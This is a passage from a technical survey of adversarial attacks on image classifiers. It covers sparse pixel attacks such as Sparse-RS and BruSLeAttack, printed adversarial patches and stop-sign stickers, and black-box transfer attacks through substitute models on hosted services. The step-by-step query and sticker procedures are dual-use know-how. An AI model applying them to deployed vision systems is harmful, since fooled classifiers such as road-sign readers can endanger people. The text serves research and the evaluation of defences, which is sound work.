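| Network | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | CIFAR-10, original test set | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 22.6% | – |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% | – |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% | – |
| AlexNet | – | – | 16.0% |

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the attack's success rate as 70.97%, close to the Kaggle results. But the Kaggle images are unusually easy to attack. Some are blurred or rotated or contain random bad pixels, and the test included images that the networks had misclassified. Changing random pixels to random colours fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.7% of the Kaggle images, so many were probably close to a decision boundary.

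On the original test set, which contains cleaner pictures, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. The attack failed on 65% to 77% of them. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, its success rate was 3.6% to 6.0%. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also counts only correctly classified images.

The CIFAR-10 images were also small, so one pixel is 0.1% of each, compared with 0.002% of the 227 by 227 pixel images that AlexNet received. The attack failed on about 84% of the 150 ImageNet images, although AlexNet was a weak classifier with an accuracy of 57%. A longer search might have succeeded on more of them, since Su and colleagues kept the same population and number of rounds for a search space 50 times larger.

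### CornerSearch: testing every pixel

A CIFAR-10 image is small enough for an attack to test every pixel. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch sets each pixel in turn to the eight corners of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. Testing every pixel this way takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 queries, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that differential evolution used on average per image.

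If no single change flips the label, CornerSearch combines several. For each wrong class, it ranks the one-pixel changes by how much they raise that class's score relative to the correct class's. It then draws random combinations from the top 100, starting with pairs and increasing the number of pixels until the label flips. It is 199 times as likely to draw the top-ranked change as the hundredth.

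CornerSearch ranks pixels by the effect of the full colour change, so it can find an effective pixel even where small changes to the original colour barely affect the classifier's output. A gradient-based ranking can miss such a pixel. Because CornerSearch tests pixels separately, its ranking doesn't detect those that work only together. Its random combinations may include them by chance, but only if each pixel ranks in the top 100 on its own.

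On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch fooled a Network in Network classifier on 99.6% of images when allowed to change up to 50 pixels. It changed a median of 2 pixels and a mean of 2.75, compared with a mean of 16.55 for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on the same network. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels and SparseFool changed a median of 101, but CornerSearch took about 55 times as long and failed on 7% of images. Its first stage alone requires 401,408 queries for a 224 by 224 image.

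### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the exhaustive test. Their attack always changes exactly k pixels, and it works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and set each to a random corner colour. Query the network and compute the loss from its scores.
2. Restore a random share of the k pixels to their original colours, and replace them with the same number of new random pixels in random corner colours.
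3. Query the network again. Keep the swap if the loss has improved, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

The share of pixels swapped in step 2 shrinks on a fixed schedule, much as gradient methods reduce their step size. An untargeted ImageNet attack with 150 pixels and 10,000 queries swaps about 22 pixels at a time at first, 11 after 50 queries and 2 near the end.

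Croce and colleagues tested it on undefended ImageNet networks, with up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack | Network | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 50 pixels | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Untargeted, 50 pixels | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Untargeted, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
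| Untargeted, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Targeted, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| Targeted, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The means are much higher than the medians partly because a failed attack counts as using the full allowance. In the second row, the 5.4% of attacks that failed account for almost half of the mean.

Croce and colleagues explain the low query counts with a simplified case, a linear classifier whose $d$ inputs are each 0 or 1. Finding the $k$ most useful inputs exactly would take on the order of $d$ queries. An attacker who is content with any $k$ of the best $m$ inputs, and swaps one per query, needs on average fewer than

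$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}$$

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. With that many inputs and k = 50, this bound is about 31,000 queries if all 50 must be among the best 1% of inputs, and about 3,000 if the best 10% will do. Random search therefore takes more queries when fewer sets of pixels would work, which fits the much higher query counts for targeted attacks.

### What the gradient attacks missed

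Sparse-RS also beat attacks that had full access to the network. With 50 pixels, it raised the ResNet-50's error rate to 95.8% (counting images misclassified without any attack). PGD0 reached 81.2% with true gradients and only 51.8% with gradients estimated from queries. CornerSearch reached 72.0% on a smaller sample, using 600,000 queries per image. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD0's weakness to the discrete pixel budget. A random swap can replace one pixel with another at full strength in a single query, and the measured loss shows whether the swap helped.

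This comparison is better evidence about the gradient attacks of the time than about gradients in general. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50 that could change up to 150 individual colour values, instead of whole pixels, the gradient attack PDPGD succeeded on 94.2% of images and Sparse-RS on 80.0%. Sparse-PGD, a later gradient attack, closed much of the remaining gap. Evaluators still run Sparse-RS alongside gradient attacks, partly because gradient masking doesn't affect it.

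*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes Sparse-RS as slow where the gradient is informative, because Sparse-RS picks both pixels and colours blindly. It identifies the sign of the gradient at a single pixel as the gradient's most reliable information, and proposes using that sign to set a new pixel directly to an extreme colour. As in Sparse-RS, the attack then accepts or rejects the change by its measured effect on the loss. The attack needs access to the model's gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when only the outputs are visible.

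### Learning from earlier queries

Sparse-RS does not use rejected swaps, although each one provides some information about the pixels involved. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses this information to guide its search. It first generates a random image in which every pixel has one of the eight corner colours. Every changed pixel takes its colour from this image, so the search only has to find the mask.

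The attack uses a Bayesian model to give each pixel a weight, starting from an initial guess about the pixel's influence and updating it after every query. The weight rises if removing the pixel from the mask has often made the loss worse. In each round, the attack draws which pixels to keep from the current mask, favouring those with high weights, and replaces the rest with pixels from outside the mask. When choosing the new pixels, it also favours places where the random image differs strongly from the original, since a larger change may reach the decision boundary sooner.

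Vo and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often than Sparse-RS with up to 10,000 queries, and they also demonstrated it on Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. A better search can help more in targeted attacks, where Sparse-RS needs thousands of queries, because untargeted attacks on undefended networks leave little room for improvement. In one targeted example, their attack made two ResNet-50 networks label a minibus as a warplane by changing 80 pixels but needed 220 for a vision transformer, though a single image can't establish that transformers are more robust.

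*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, 2025) replaces the table of weights with reinforcement learning. The attack alternates between "remember" and "forget" phases and uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a network's random choices more likely when a high reward follows them. It targets both image classifiers and object detectors. A follow-up, *SegPAR* (2026), attacks networks that label every pixel of a scene, using only their predicted labels.

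BruSLeAttack remains a common point of comparison. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a greedy query attack, uses it as the baseline when pixels may change by any amount. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against query attacks, calls it the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks and tests the defence against it, changing 10 or 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 300 on ImageNet.

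An attacker who sees only labels has a harder task, because the label shows no progress until the image crosses a decision boundary. These attacks typically start from an image that already gets the label the attacker wants, often a real picture of another class, and restore as many pixels from the original image as they can without losing that label. SparseEvo, the evolutionary attack in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (2022), needs only labels. *RLGPA* (2026) also uses only labels and guides the search with reinforcement learning. It leaves score-based attacks out of its direct comparisons because scores contain more information than labels.

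### Fewer pixels or fainter ones

Sparse-RS gives every pixel it changes one of the eight corner colours of the RGB cube, so the changes often show up as bright specks. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, call the attack's effectiveness questionable for this reason. In their CIFAR-10 example, Sparse-RS scored 0.867 and their own attack 0.998 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.963 and 0.991. Croce and colleagues accept that sparse changes are visible, but point out that they leave the picture's content intact and can work in the physical world. The objection matters most when a person might inspect the image.

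Williams and Li search for perturbations that both fool the network and have a small L2 norm. They allow each colour value to move fully up, move fully down or stay as it is, and they evolve a population of such perturbations. New candidates exchange pixels with one another and then undergo random swaps like those of Sparse-RS. Three rules decide which of two candidates is better:

- If only one fools the network, that one wins.
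- If both do, the one with the smaller L2 norm wins.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

Sparse-RS stops as soon as the label flips, whereas this attack can use its remaining queries to shrink the perturbation. Before clipping to the valid range, every non-zero change has size 1, so the L2 norm is the square root of the number of changed colour values. The attack therefore makes the perturbation less visible by changing fewer values, but it still moves each of those values to an extreme.

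Williams and Li limited attacks to 1,000 queries and 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, and to 5,000 queries and 150 pixels on ImageNet. They report higher success with fewer changed pixels than GreedyFool, SAPF and Sparse-RS, although they adapted Sparse-RS to pursue the same two goals.

Fainter changes usually require more pixels. On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack changed each colour channel of its pixel by 123 to 145 levels out of 255 on average. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) uses the same kind of search but penalises visible changes, and spreads the attack over five pixels with an average change of 19.39 levels per channel.

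Croce and Hein also tested a less visible version of CornerSearch, in which a pixel can only become brighter or darker, by an amount that depends on how much the colours vary around it. Pixels in uniform areas, or along perfectly horizontal or vertical edges, can't change. The original CornerSearch reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.2% with 10 pixels, while the less visible version reduced it only to 52.4% with up to 100.

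## Placing noise inside a chosen region

The attacks described so far can change pixels anywhere in an image, but a printed sticker covers only one connected area. To represent a sticker, the mask $m$ is a block of ones surrounded by zeros, and the attack optimises the noise values inside the block. The attacker can fix the block's position in advance or let the attack choose it as well.

### Adding noise or replacing pixels

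Added noise leaves the original pixels in place and changes their values:

$$x' = x + m \odot p$$

Replacement noise removes the pixels under the mask and puts new ones there:

$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Suppose an attacker applies a noise value of 0.3 to the same pixel in two images, and that pixel has brightness 0.2 in one and 0.9 in the other. Adding the noise gives 0.5 and 1.2, and clipping lowers the 1.2 to 1. Replacing the pixel's value with the noise gives 0.3 in both images, hiding the original pixel as a sticker would.

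On a single image with no magnitude limit, replacing pixel values and adding noise to them can produce the same pictures, since replacing 0.2 with 0.3 is the same as adding 0.1. The choice matters when the same noise has to work on many images. It also matters under a magnitude limit, where attackers add noise and the original picture stays visible underneath.

### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a patch that makes a classifier output a chosen class whatever else is in the picture. An operator $A(p, x, l, t)$ applies a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch $p$ and then pastes it over the image $x$ at location $l$. The patch solves

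$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log F(A(p, x, l, t))_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Each training step draws a random image, transformation and location, pastes in the patch and updates it using the gradient. Because the objective is an average over these draws, the patch can't depend on a particular background or position. Brown and colleagues adapted this averaging from Expectation over Transformation, a method for making adversarial objects that still work when the viewpoint changes.

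In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown et al. (2017) trained patches on five ImageNet networks together, on one network alone, and on four networks for use against the fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 random images, placing the patch at random. A photograph of a toaster, used as a control, was much less effective than a toaster patch of the same size. However, according to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), the patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of conditions, even when the attacker had access to the model. A patch disguised as an ordinary design had to cover about 35%.

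Brown and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it on a table beside a banana. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added, and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. The patch had some effect on a commercial recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. These were demonstrations, without success rates over many scenes.

### LaVAN: smaller patches and their position

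LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise) works only on digital images. Karmon and colleagues used a 42 by 42 pixel square in 299 by 299 pixel images, or 2% of the image, and usually placed it near a corner so that it didn't cover the main object. Their attack uses the replacement formula and maximises the target class's logit minus the logit of the current top-scoring class.

They first made a separate patch for each image and position. They then trained patches for 14 target classes, drawing a random image and position at every step, as Brown and colleagues had done. In both experiments they allowed noise values outside the valid range, and they repeated the second with only valid values. The table shows the results on Inception-v3.

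| Patch | Noise values | Target with at least 90% confidence | Target most likely | Original class no longer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, one position | Unrestricted | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Unseen images, bottom right corner | Unrestricted | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Unseen images, bottom right corner | Valid | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Unseen images, positions across the picture | Unrestricted | 83% | – | 97% |

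Only the third row describes noise that an ordinary image file can store. A patch made for one position failed when moved by a single pixel, while patches trained on random positions worked almost anywhere. The 83% in the last row is nearly twice the figure for the corner, possibly because many of the other positions cover the object.

Karmon and colleagues tested only one patch size, so their experiments don't show how success changes with area. Their 2% patch also isn't directly comparable with Brown and colleagues' 10% patch, which had to work when rotated and resized.

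Confidence depended heavily on the target class. A valid-range patch for "baseball" gave that label a mean confidence above 0.9 on most types of image, while the patch for "volcano" mostly stayed below 0.3. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a local texture more easily than a large overall shape. Some images were also hard to attack, such as pictures of academic gowns, on which the baseball patch reached only 0.18 and no other patch exceeded 0.02.

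The two groups disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues think a classifier learns to find the most salient item in a scene, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. To test this, Karmon and colleagues used gradient steps to change the attacked images until the network no longer made the mistake, and recorded where the changes were largest. In six of eight measurements, the square with the most change overlapped the patch in 0.1% to 0.7% of cases. In the other two, it overlapped in just over 5%. A square placed at random would overlap the patch about 3% of the time.

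This is weak evidence against the salience explanation, because a gradient measures the effect of small changes. A strong patch may saturate the network so that small changes to the patch have no effect, even though removing it would restore the original label.

### Finding where the stickers should go

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked real road signs. They added noise under a mask and minimised

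$$\lambda\,\|m \odot p\| + \text{NPS}(p) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(x_i + T_i(m \odot p),\, t)\right]$$

The images $x_i$ are photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, along with synthetic variations. The function $T_i$ rotates and stretches the noise to fit the sign in each image, and $t$ is the target label. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the noise, NPS multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, so the product is zero if the colour matches one of them.

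Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the position of the mask affected the attack's success, and used a sparse perturbation to choose it:

1. Optimise the noise with an L1 penalty and a mask that covers the whole sign. The penalty concentrates the noise in the areas where the classifier is most vulnerable.
2. Inspect the result and place a smaller mask over those areas, shaped to look like graffiti.
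3. Optimise the noise again inside the new mask, this time with an L2 penalty.

This method turns a sparse perturbation directly into a mask, although a person chooses the final position. Eykholt and colleagues don't give success rates for other positions, so it's unclear how much the L1 step helps. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reused their published sticker positions for stop signs because the code for finding positions wasn't public.

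Eykholt and colleagues photographed the signs at 15 combinations of distance and angle, and filmed stop signs from a moving car. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label. They built the first two networks themselves, both small sign classifiers.

| Object and change | Network | Still photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full printed poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
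| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Microwave, one sticker | Inception-v3 | 90% | – |
| Coffee mug, one sticker | Inception-v3 | 71.4% | – |

Each of the 15 photographs counts for nearly seven percentage points. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it as expected. When they cropped at random, the target rates for the black and white stickers fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. But LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%, which could be just as dangerous on a road. The attack requires the classifier's weights, and these experiments don't test the separate detector that a car would use to find the sign.

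Karmon and colleagues find the result less surprising than it looks because many signs are little more than coloured rectangles on a plain background. Rectangular stickers therefore disturb the features that identify these signs.

Later attacks choose the position automatically. According to *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), one attack uses reinforcement learning to select a patch's position and texture, and another produces the pattern and location together for each image.

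### Group masks in Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu optimise the position with the method that Sparse-PGD uses for single pixels. The budget now limits the number of groups, where a group can be a row, a column, a square patch or any other shape. A group mask $v$ has one entry for each place where the shape fits. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels fits in 30 × 30 = 900 places in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack turns the group mask into a pixel mask:

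$$m = \min(\text{TConv}(v, k),\, 1)$$

The kernel $k$ is a small array of zeros and ones that defines the shape. The transposed convolution, TConv, places a copy of the kernel at every selected position and adds the copies. Suppose the kernel is (1, 1, 1) and the image is a row of five pixels. The group mask (1, 0, 1) selects the first and third positions, which gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) plus (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), or (1, 1, 2, 1, 1). Taking the minimum of each entry and 1 turns the 2 into a 1, so the final mask covers all five pixels.

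The rest of the attack works as before, except that it uses a continuous stand-in for $v$ instead of $m$. It updates each position's score using the sum of the mask gradients over the pixels the shape would cover there. The attack therefore compares whole patches, so a single sensitive pixel may not be enough to determine where a patch goes.

The budget counts every selected group, even when fewer would cover the same pixels. In the row of five, (1, 1, 1) covers the same pixels as (1, 0, 1) but uses three groups instead of two. Finding the smallest number of groups is difficult in general, so Zhong and Liu accept this waste, which averaged below 5% in their measurements for budgets of fewer than five patches.

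The table shows robust accuracy in percent for undefended networks. LOAP is an earlier gradient attack that optimises the location of a patch. Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-RS to handle groups. The last column shows results for both versions of Sparse-PGD combined with Sparse-RS.

| Dataset and region | Pixels | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
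| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 22.5 | – | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 54.8 | – | 5.2 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Zhong and Liu also give figures for one 14 by 14 patch on ImageNet-100, but most of them repeat the CIFAR-10 figures for the 5 by 5 patch. Accuracies such as 1.7% are impossible with 500 test images, so the row was probably copied by mistake.

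Forcing the pixels together weakens the attack only a little on these networks. With 20 pixels in any position, Sparse-PGD had reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.0%. The constraint weakens attacks much more on object detectors, which must find several objects in one picture. On the detector YOLOv8, 1,600 scattered pixels lowered the mean average precision from 55.1 to 15.5, while 100 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the same total area, lowered it only to 40.1.

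Limiting the magnitude of the noise makes the patch look like a faint watermark. On ImageNet-100, a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, with changes of at most 8/255, reduced the network's accuracy from 83.0% to 2.0%. A circle of 208 pixels reduced it to 44.2% at the same limit and to 8.8% at 64/255. As with scattered pixels, fainter noise must cover a larger area to have the same effect.

### Masks for training and for protecting photographs

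In *AdvMask* (2022), Yang, Li and colleagues use a sparse attack to improve ordinary classification. Methods such as Cutout delete random squares from training images so that the network learns to recognise partly hidden objects. AdvMask instead deletes squares around the pixels the attack selects, so the network must learn to use other parts of the image.

The attack has the same design as AutoAdversary, in which an encoder and a sharpened sigmoid produce the mask. Yang and colleagues limit the magnitude of the noise because strong noise would fool the network by changing only a few pixels, too few to guide the deletions. They then discard the noise and keep the mask. For CIFAR-10, they draw squares 2 to 15 pixels wide around some of the selected points until the squares cover 20% to 40% of the image. A limit on overlap prevents the squares from merging and hiding the whole object.

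On CIFAR-10, AdvMask raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.28% to 96.44%, while GridMask, which deletes a regular grid, reached 96.38%. On a set of flower photographs, AdvMask raised accuracy from 80.20% to 91.57%, while GridMask reached 90.19%. To test whether the attack's choice of points mattered, Yang and colleagues placed the same squares around random points. In this comparison, a ResNet-18 reached 95.66% with random points and 96.23% with AdvMask, and a ResNet-50 reached 95.61% with random points and 96.69% with AdvMask.

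The selected points seem to help, but by about one percentage point or less on CIFAR-10, and the main CIFAR results are the best of several runs. The mask is useful for choosing regions, but deleting only the selected pixels, without squares around them, reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 92.96%.

*DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses masked noise to protect photographs from inpainting models, which keep one part of a picture and generate the rest from a text prompt. For example, someone could keep a celebrity's face and generate a scene of their arrest. Protective noise outside the kept part never reaches the model, and the person who publishes the photograph can't know which mask an editor will draw.

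An inpainting model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, using its own estimate of the noise. Choi and colleagues found that these models already reproduce fine details of the kept face at the first step, so their protection targets that step. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_T;\, M,\, x+\delta)\|_2^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \eta$$

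Here $M$ marks the part to keep, $x_T$ is the random starting noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise to remove. The protective noise $\delta$ makes this estimate as large as possible. Before each PGD step, the method draws a new mask by moving points on the outline of the sensitive area inwards by random amounts. Brown and colleagues varied the position of the patch for a similar reason.

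Choi and colleagues tested 42 images with five masks and ten prompts each, for a total of 2,100 edits. They used one mask per image for the optimisation and drew the other four by hand. The table scores how closely each edit followed the prompt, so a lower score means better protection. PhotoGuard is an earlier method that optimises its noise for a single mask.

| Protection | Mask used in the optimisation | New masks |
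|---|---|---|
| None | 24.40 | 24.29 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.17 | 23.30 |
| DiffusionGuard | 18.95 | 21.84 |

With a new mask, DiffusionGuard kept 45% of its effect on this score, while PhotoGuard kept 31%. Training on varied masks improved every measure on the new masks, but protection still depends strongly on which region the editor keeps.

### Which methods descend from sparse attacks

These methods all multiply noise or an image by a mask, but they didn't necessarily grow out of sparse attacks. Multiplying by zeros is the obvious way to leave part of an image unchanged, and researchers arrive at it for different reasons. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses a mask to save queries. Like the label-only attacks described earlier, its attack starts from a picture of the target class and moves towards the original image in random steps. It multiplies each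 step by a mask of continuous values, the current difference between the two pictures, so that the step mainly changes the areas where they still differ. With 15,000 queries, this raised the success rate on ImageNet from 33% to 44%.

| Method | What its researchers credit | Link to sparse attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | Expectation over Transformation | Shared formula |
| LaVAN | Standard gradient attacks | Shared formula |
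| Road-sign stickers | The tendency of an L1 penalty to give sparse solutions | A sparse perturbation guides the mask |
| Group masks | SAIF and an earlier group norm | Direct extension |
| AdvMask | Sparse attacks and network pruning | Direct use |
| DiffusionGuard | PhotoGuard and PGD | Shared formula |
| Brunner and colleagues' query attack | Differences between the two images | Shared formula |

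The researchers who developed the patches knew of sparse attacks but didn't build on them. Brown and colleagues mention JSMA only as another type of attack, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their patch as a variant of Expectation over Transformation. Karmon and colleagues contrast their connected patch with JSMA's scattered pixels. Zhong and Liu classify both patches as structured sparse perturbations, but this describes the shape of the changes rather than where the idea came from.

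The sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues is harder to trace to earlier sparse attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the attack's first step as an L1 attack whose sparse perturbation helps to find where the stickers should go. Eykholt and colleagues justify that step by a general property of the L1 penalty and don't name an earlier sparse attack as its source. The methods that most clearly derive from sparse attacks are AdvMask, which Yang and colleagues present as the first use of sparse attacks in data augmentation, and the group version of Sparse-PGD.

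## Why an attack on one model can fool another

Most of the attacks described so far need either the gradients of the network they attack or many of its outputs. A transfer attack can require neither, because the attacker develops it on a source model instead. It succeeds only if the source and victim models make related mistakes. Researchers disagree about why they do, and nearly all the evidence comes from dense attacks.

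### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST with small non-convolutional networks. They split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. For each network, they computed perturbations just large enough to make it misclassify every test digit. These perturbations had a standard deviation of about 0.06. They then tested the other two networks on the altered digits, and repeated the test with the perturbations enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the victim's error rate.

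| Source and victim | Training data | Smallest perturbation | Enlarged perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B to A | Same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A to C | Different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| C to A | Different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| B to C | Different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C to B | Different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Random noise barely raised the networks' error rate, which was about 2% on unaltered digits. The smallest perturbations transferred weakly. An attack that stops as soon as the source model errs leaves the image just across that model's decision boundary, and the victim's boundary may lie slightly further on. Sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design. The enlarged perturbations from A fooled B, which was trained on the same data, far more often than they fooled C, which had the same design.

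### Attacking a model through a substitute

An attacker may have neither a suitable source model nor the data to train one. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the victim's own labels can fill the gap. Their attack trains a substitute model:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
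2. Send them to the victim and record the labels it returns.
3. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
4. For each image, compute how the substitute's output for the recorded label changes with each pixel. Move every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of that slope, and add the new image to the set.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set. After several rounds, attack the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and send the results to the victim.

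Step 4 is a search for images where the output is changing, because they give the most information about the victim's boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 images of digits become 6,400 after six rounds.

The target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on 50,000 MNIST images and hosted online. Papernot and colleagues saw only the labels it assigned. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test digits, which reached 81.20% accuracy, and another starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, which reached 67.00%. With ε = 0.3, a limit that allows very visible noise, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the digits altered using the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered using the second. These rates include the roughly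 5% of digits that it mislabelled even when unaltered.

Papernot and colleagues concluded from tests on traffic signs that a substitute's accuracy has no strong correlation with how well its attacks transfer. In those tests, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71.42%. However, their MNIST figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between accuracy and transfer across nine substitute designs, whose transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. Attacks made on a less accurate substitute can still transfer, but higher accuracy seems to help.

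The method also gets around defences that hide or distort the victim's gradients, since the attacker uses only the substitute's.

### Similar linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both adversarial examples and their transfer between models to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Linear classifiers trained on different samples of the same data learn similar weights. If deep networks resemble such classifiers, their gradients should be similar too, and a perturbation that follows one network's gradient will raise the loss of another.

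An attack can transfer even when the two models' gradients match only loosely. In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, a dense attack with ε = 0.03 raised the score by 3. Suppose a victim has weights of the same size, but their signs agree with the source's on only 60% of pixels. The attack then raises the victim's score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. That is a fifth of the effect on the source, but twenty times the typical effect of random noise. A larger ε can compensate for the smaller effect.

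To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues compared the wrong labels that different models gave to the same altered digits. When a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear, gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. Papernot and colleagues also found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the victim's. When they used logistic regression, a linear classifier, as the substitute for models hosted by Amazon and Google, the hosted models misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs, respectively. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that logistic regression can serve as a substitute for every type of classifier it studied except decision trees.

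Linear similarity between models explains an older result less well. Szegedy and colleagues computed the smallest perturbations that would fool a linear classifier, and two deeper networks misclassified only 2% and 3.9% of the altered digits. Perturbations computed for a more heavily regularised linear classifier were about 60% larger, and the same two networks misclassified 35.9% and 27.3% of those digits. The similarity may be real but too approximate for a minimal attack to transfer.

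### Shared adversarial directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues argue that adversarial examples occupy large, connected regions of the space of images, and they measure how many independent directions lead into these regions. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through that space, like rational numbers among the reals.

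A linear approximation shows why many perturbation directions can fool the same model. Suppose the shortest successful perturbation follows the gradient and has length 1. A perturbation of length 5 in another direction also succeeds if its component along the gradient is at least 1, which requires the cosine of its angle with the gradient to be at least 0.2. The squared cosines for a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/0.2² = 25 perpendicular directions can succeed. With a length of 2, at most four can. Allowing longer perturbations therefore gives the attacker more directions, and more chances that one of them also fools the victim model.

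Tramèr and colleagues found that the adversarial examples that transferred between two fully connected MNIST networks formed a space of 25 dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, and two 25-dimensional spaces placed at random in it would almost certainly meet only at the original image. The overlap between the two networks' adversarial examples must therefore come from something both networks learned. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the two networks' decision boundaries lay at similar distances from ordinary images, so a perturbation long enough to cross one boundary was often long enough to cross the other.

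*PubDef* (2023), which proposes a defence against transfer attacks, looked for a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. It took 264 adversarial versions of a test image, made on different source models, and checked whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation among them. Plots for three images showed some evidence of this for examples made on robustly trained models. Three images are too few to settle much, and the result doesn't cover ordinary networks.

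### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has done their worst:

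$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_\delta\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}$$

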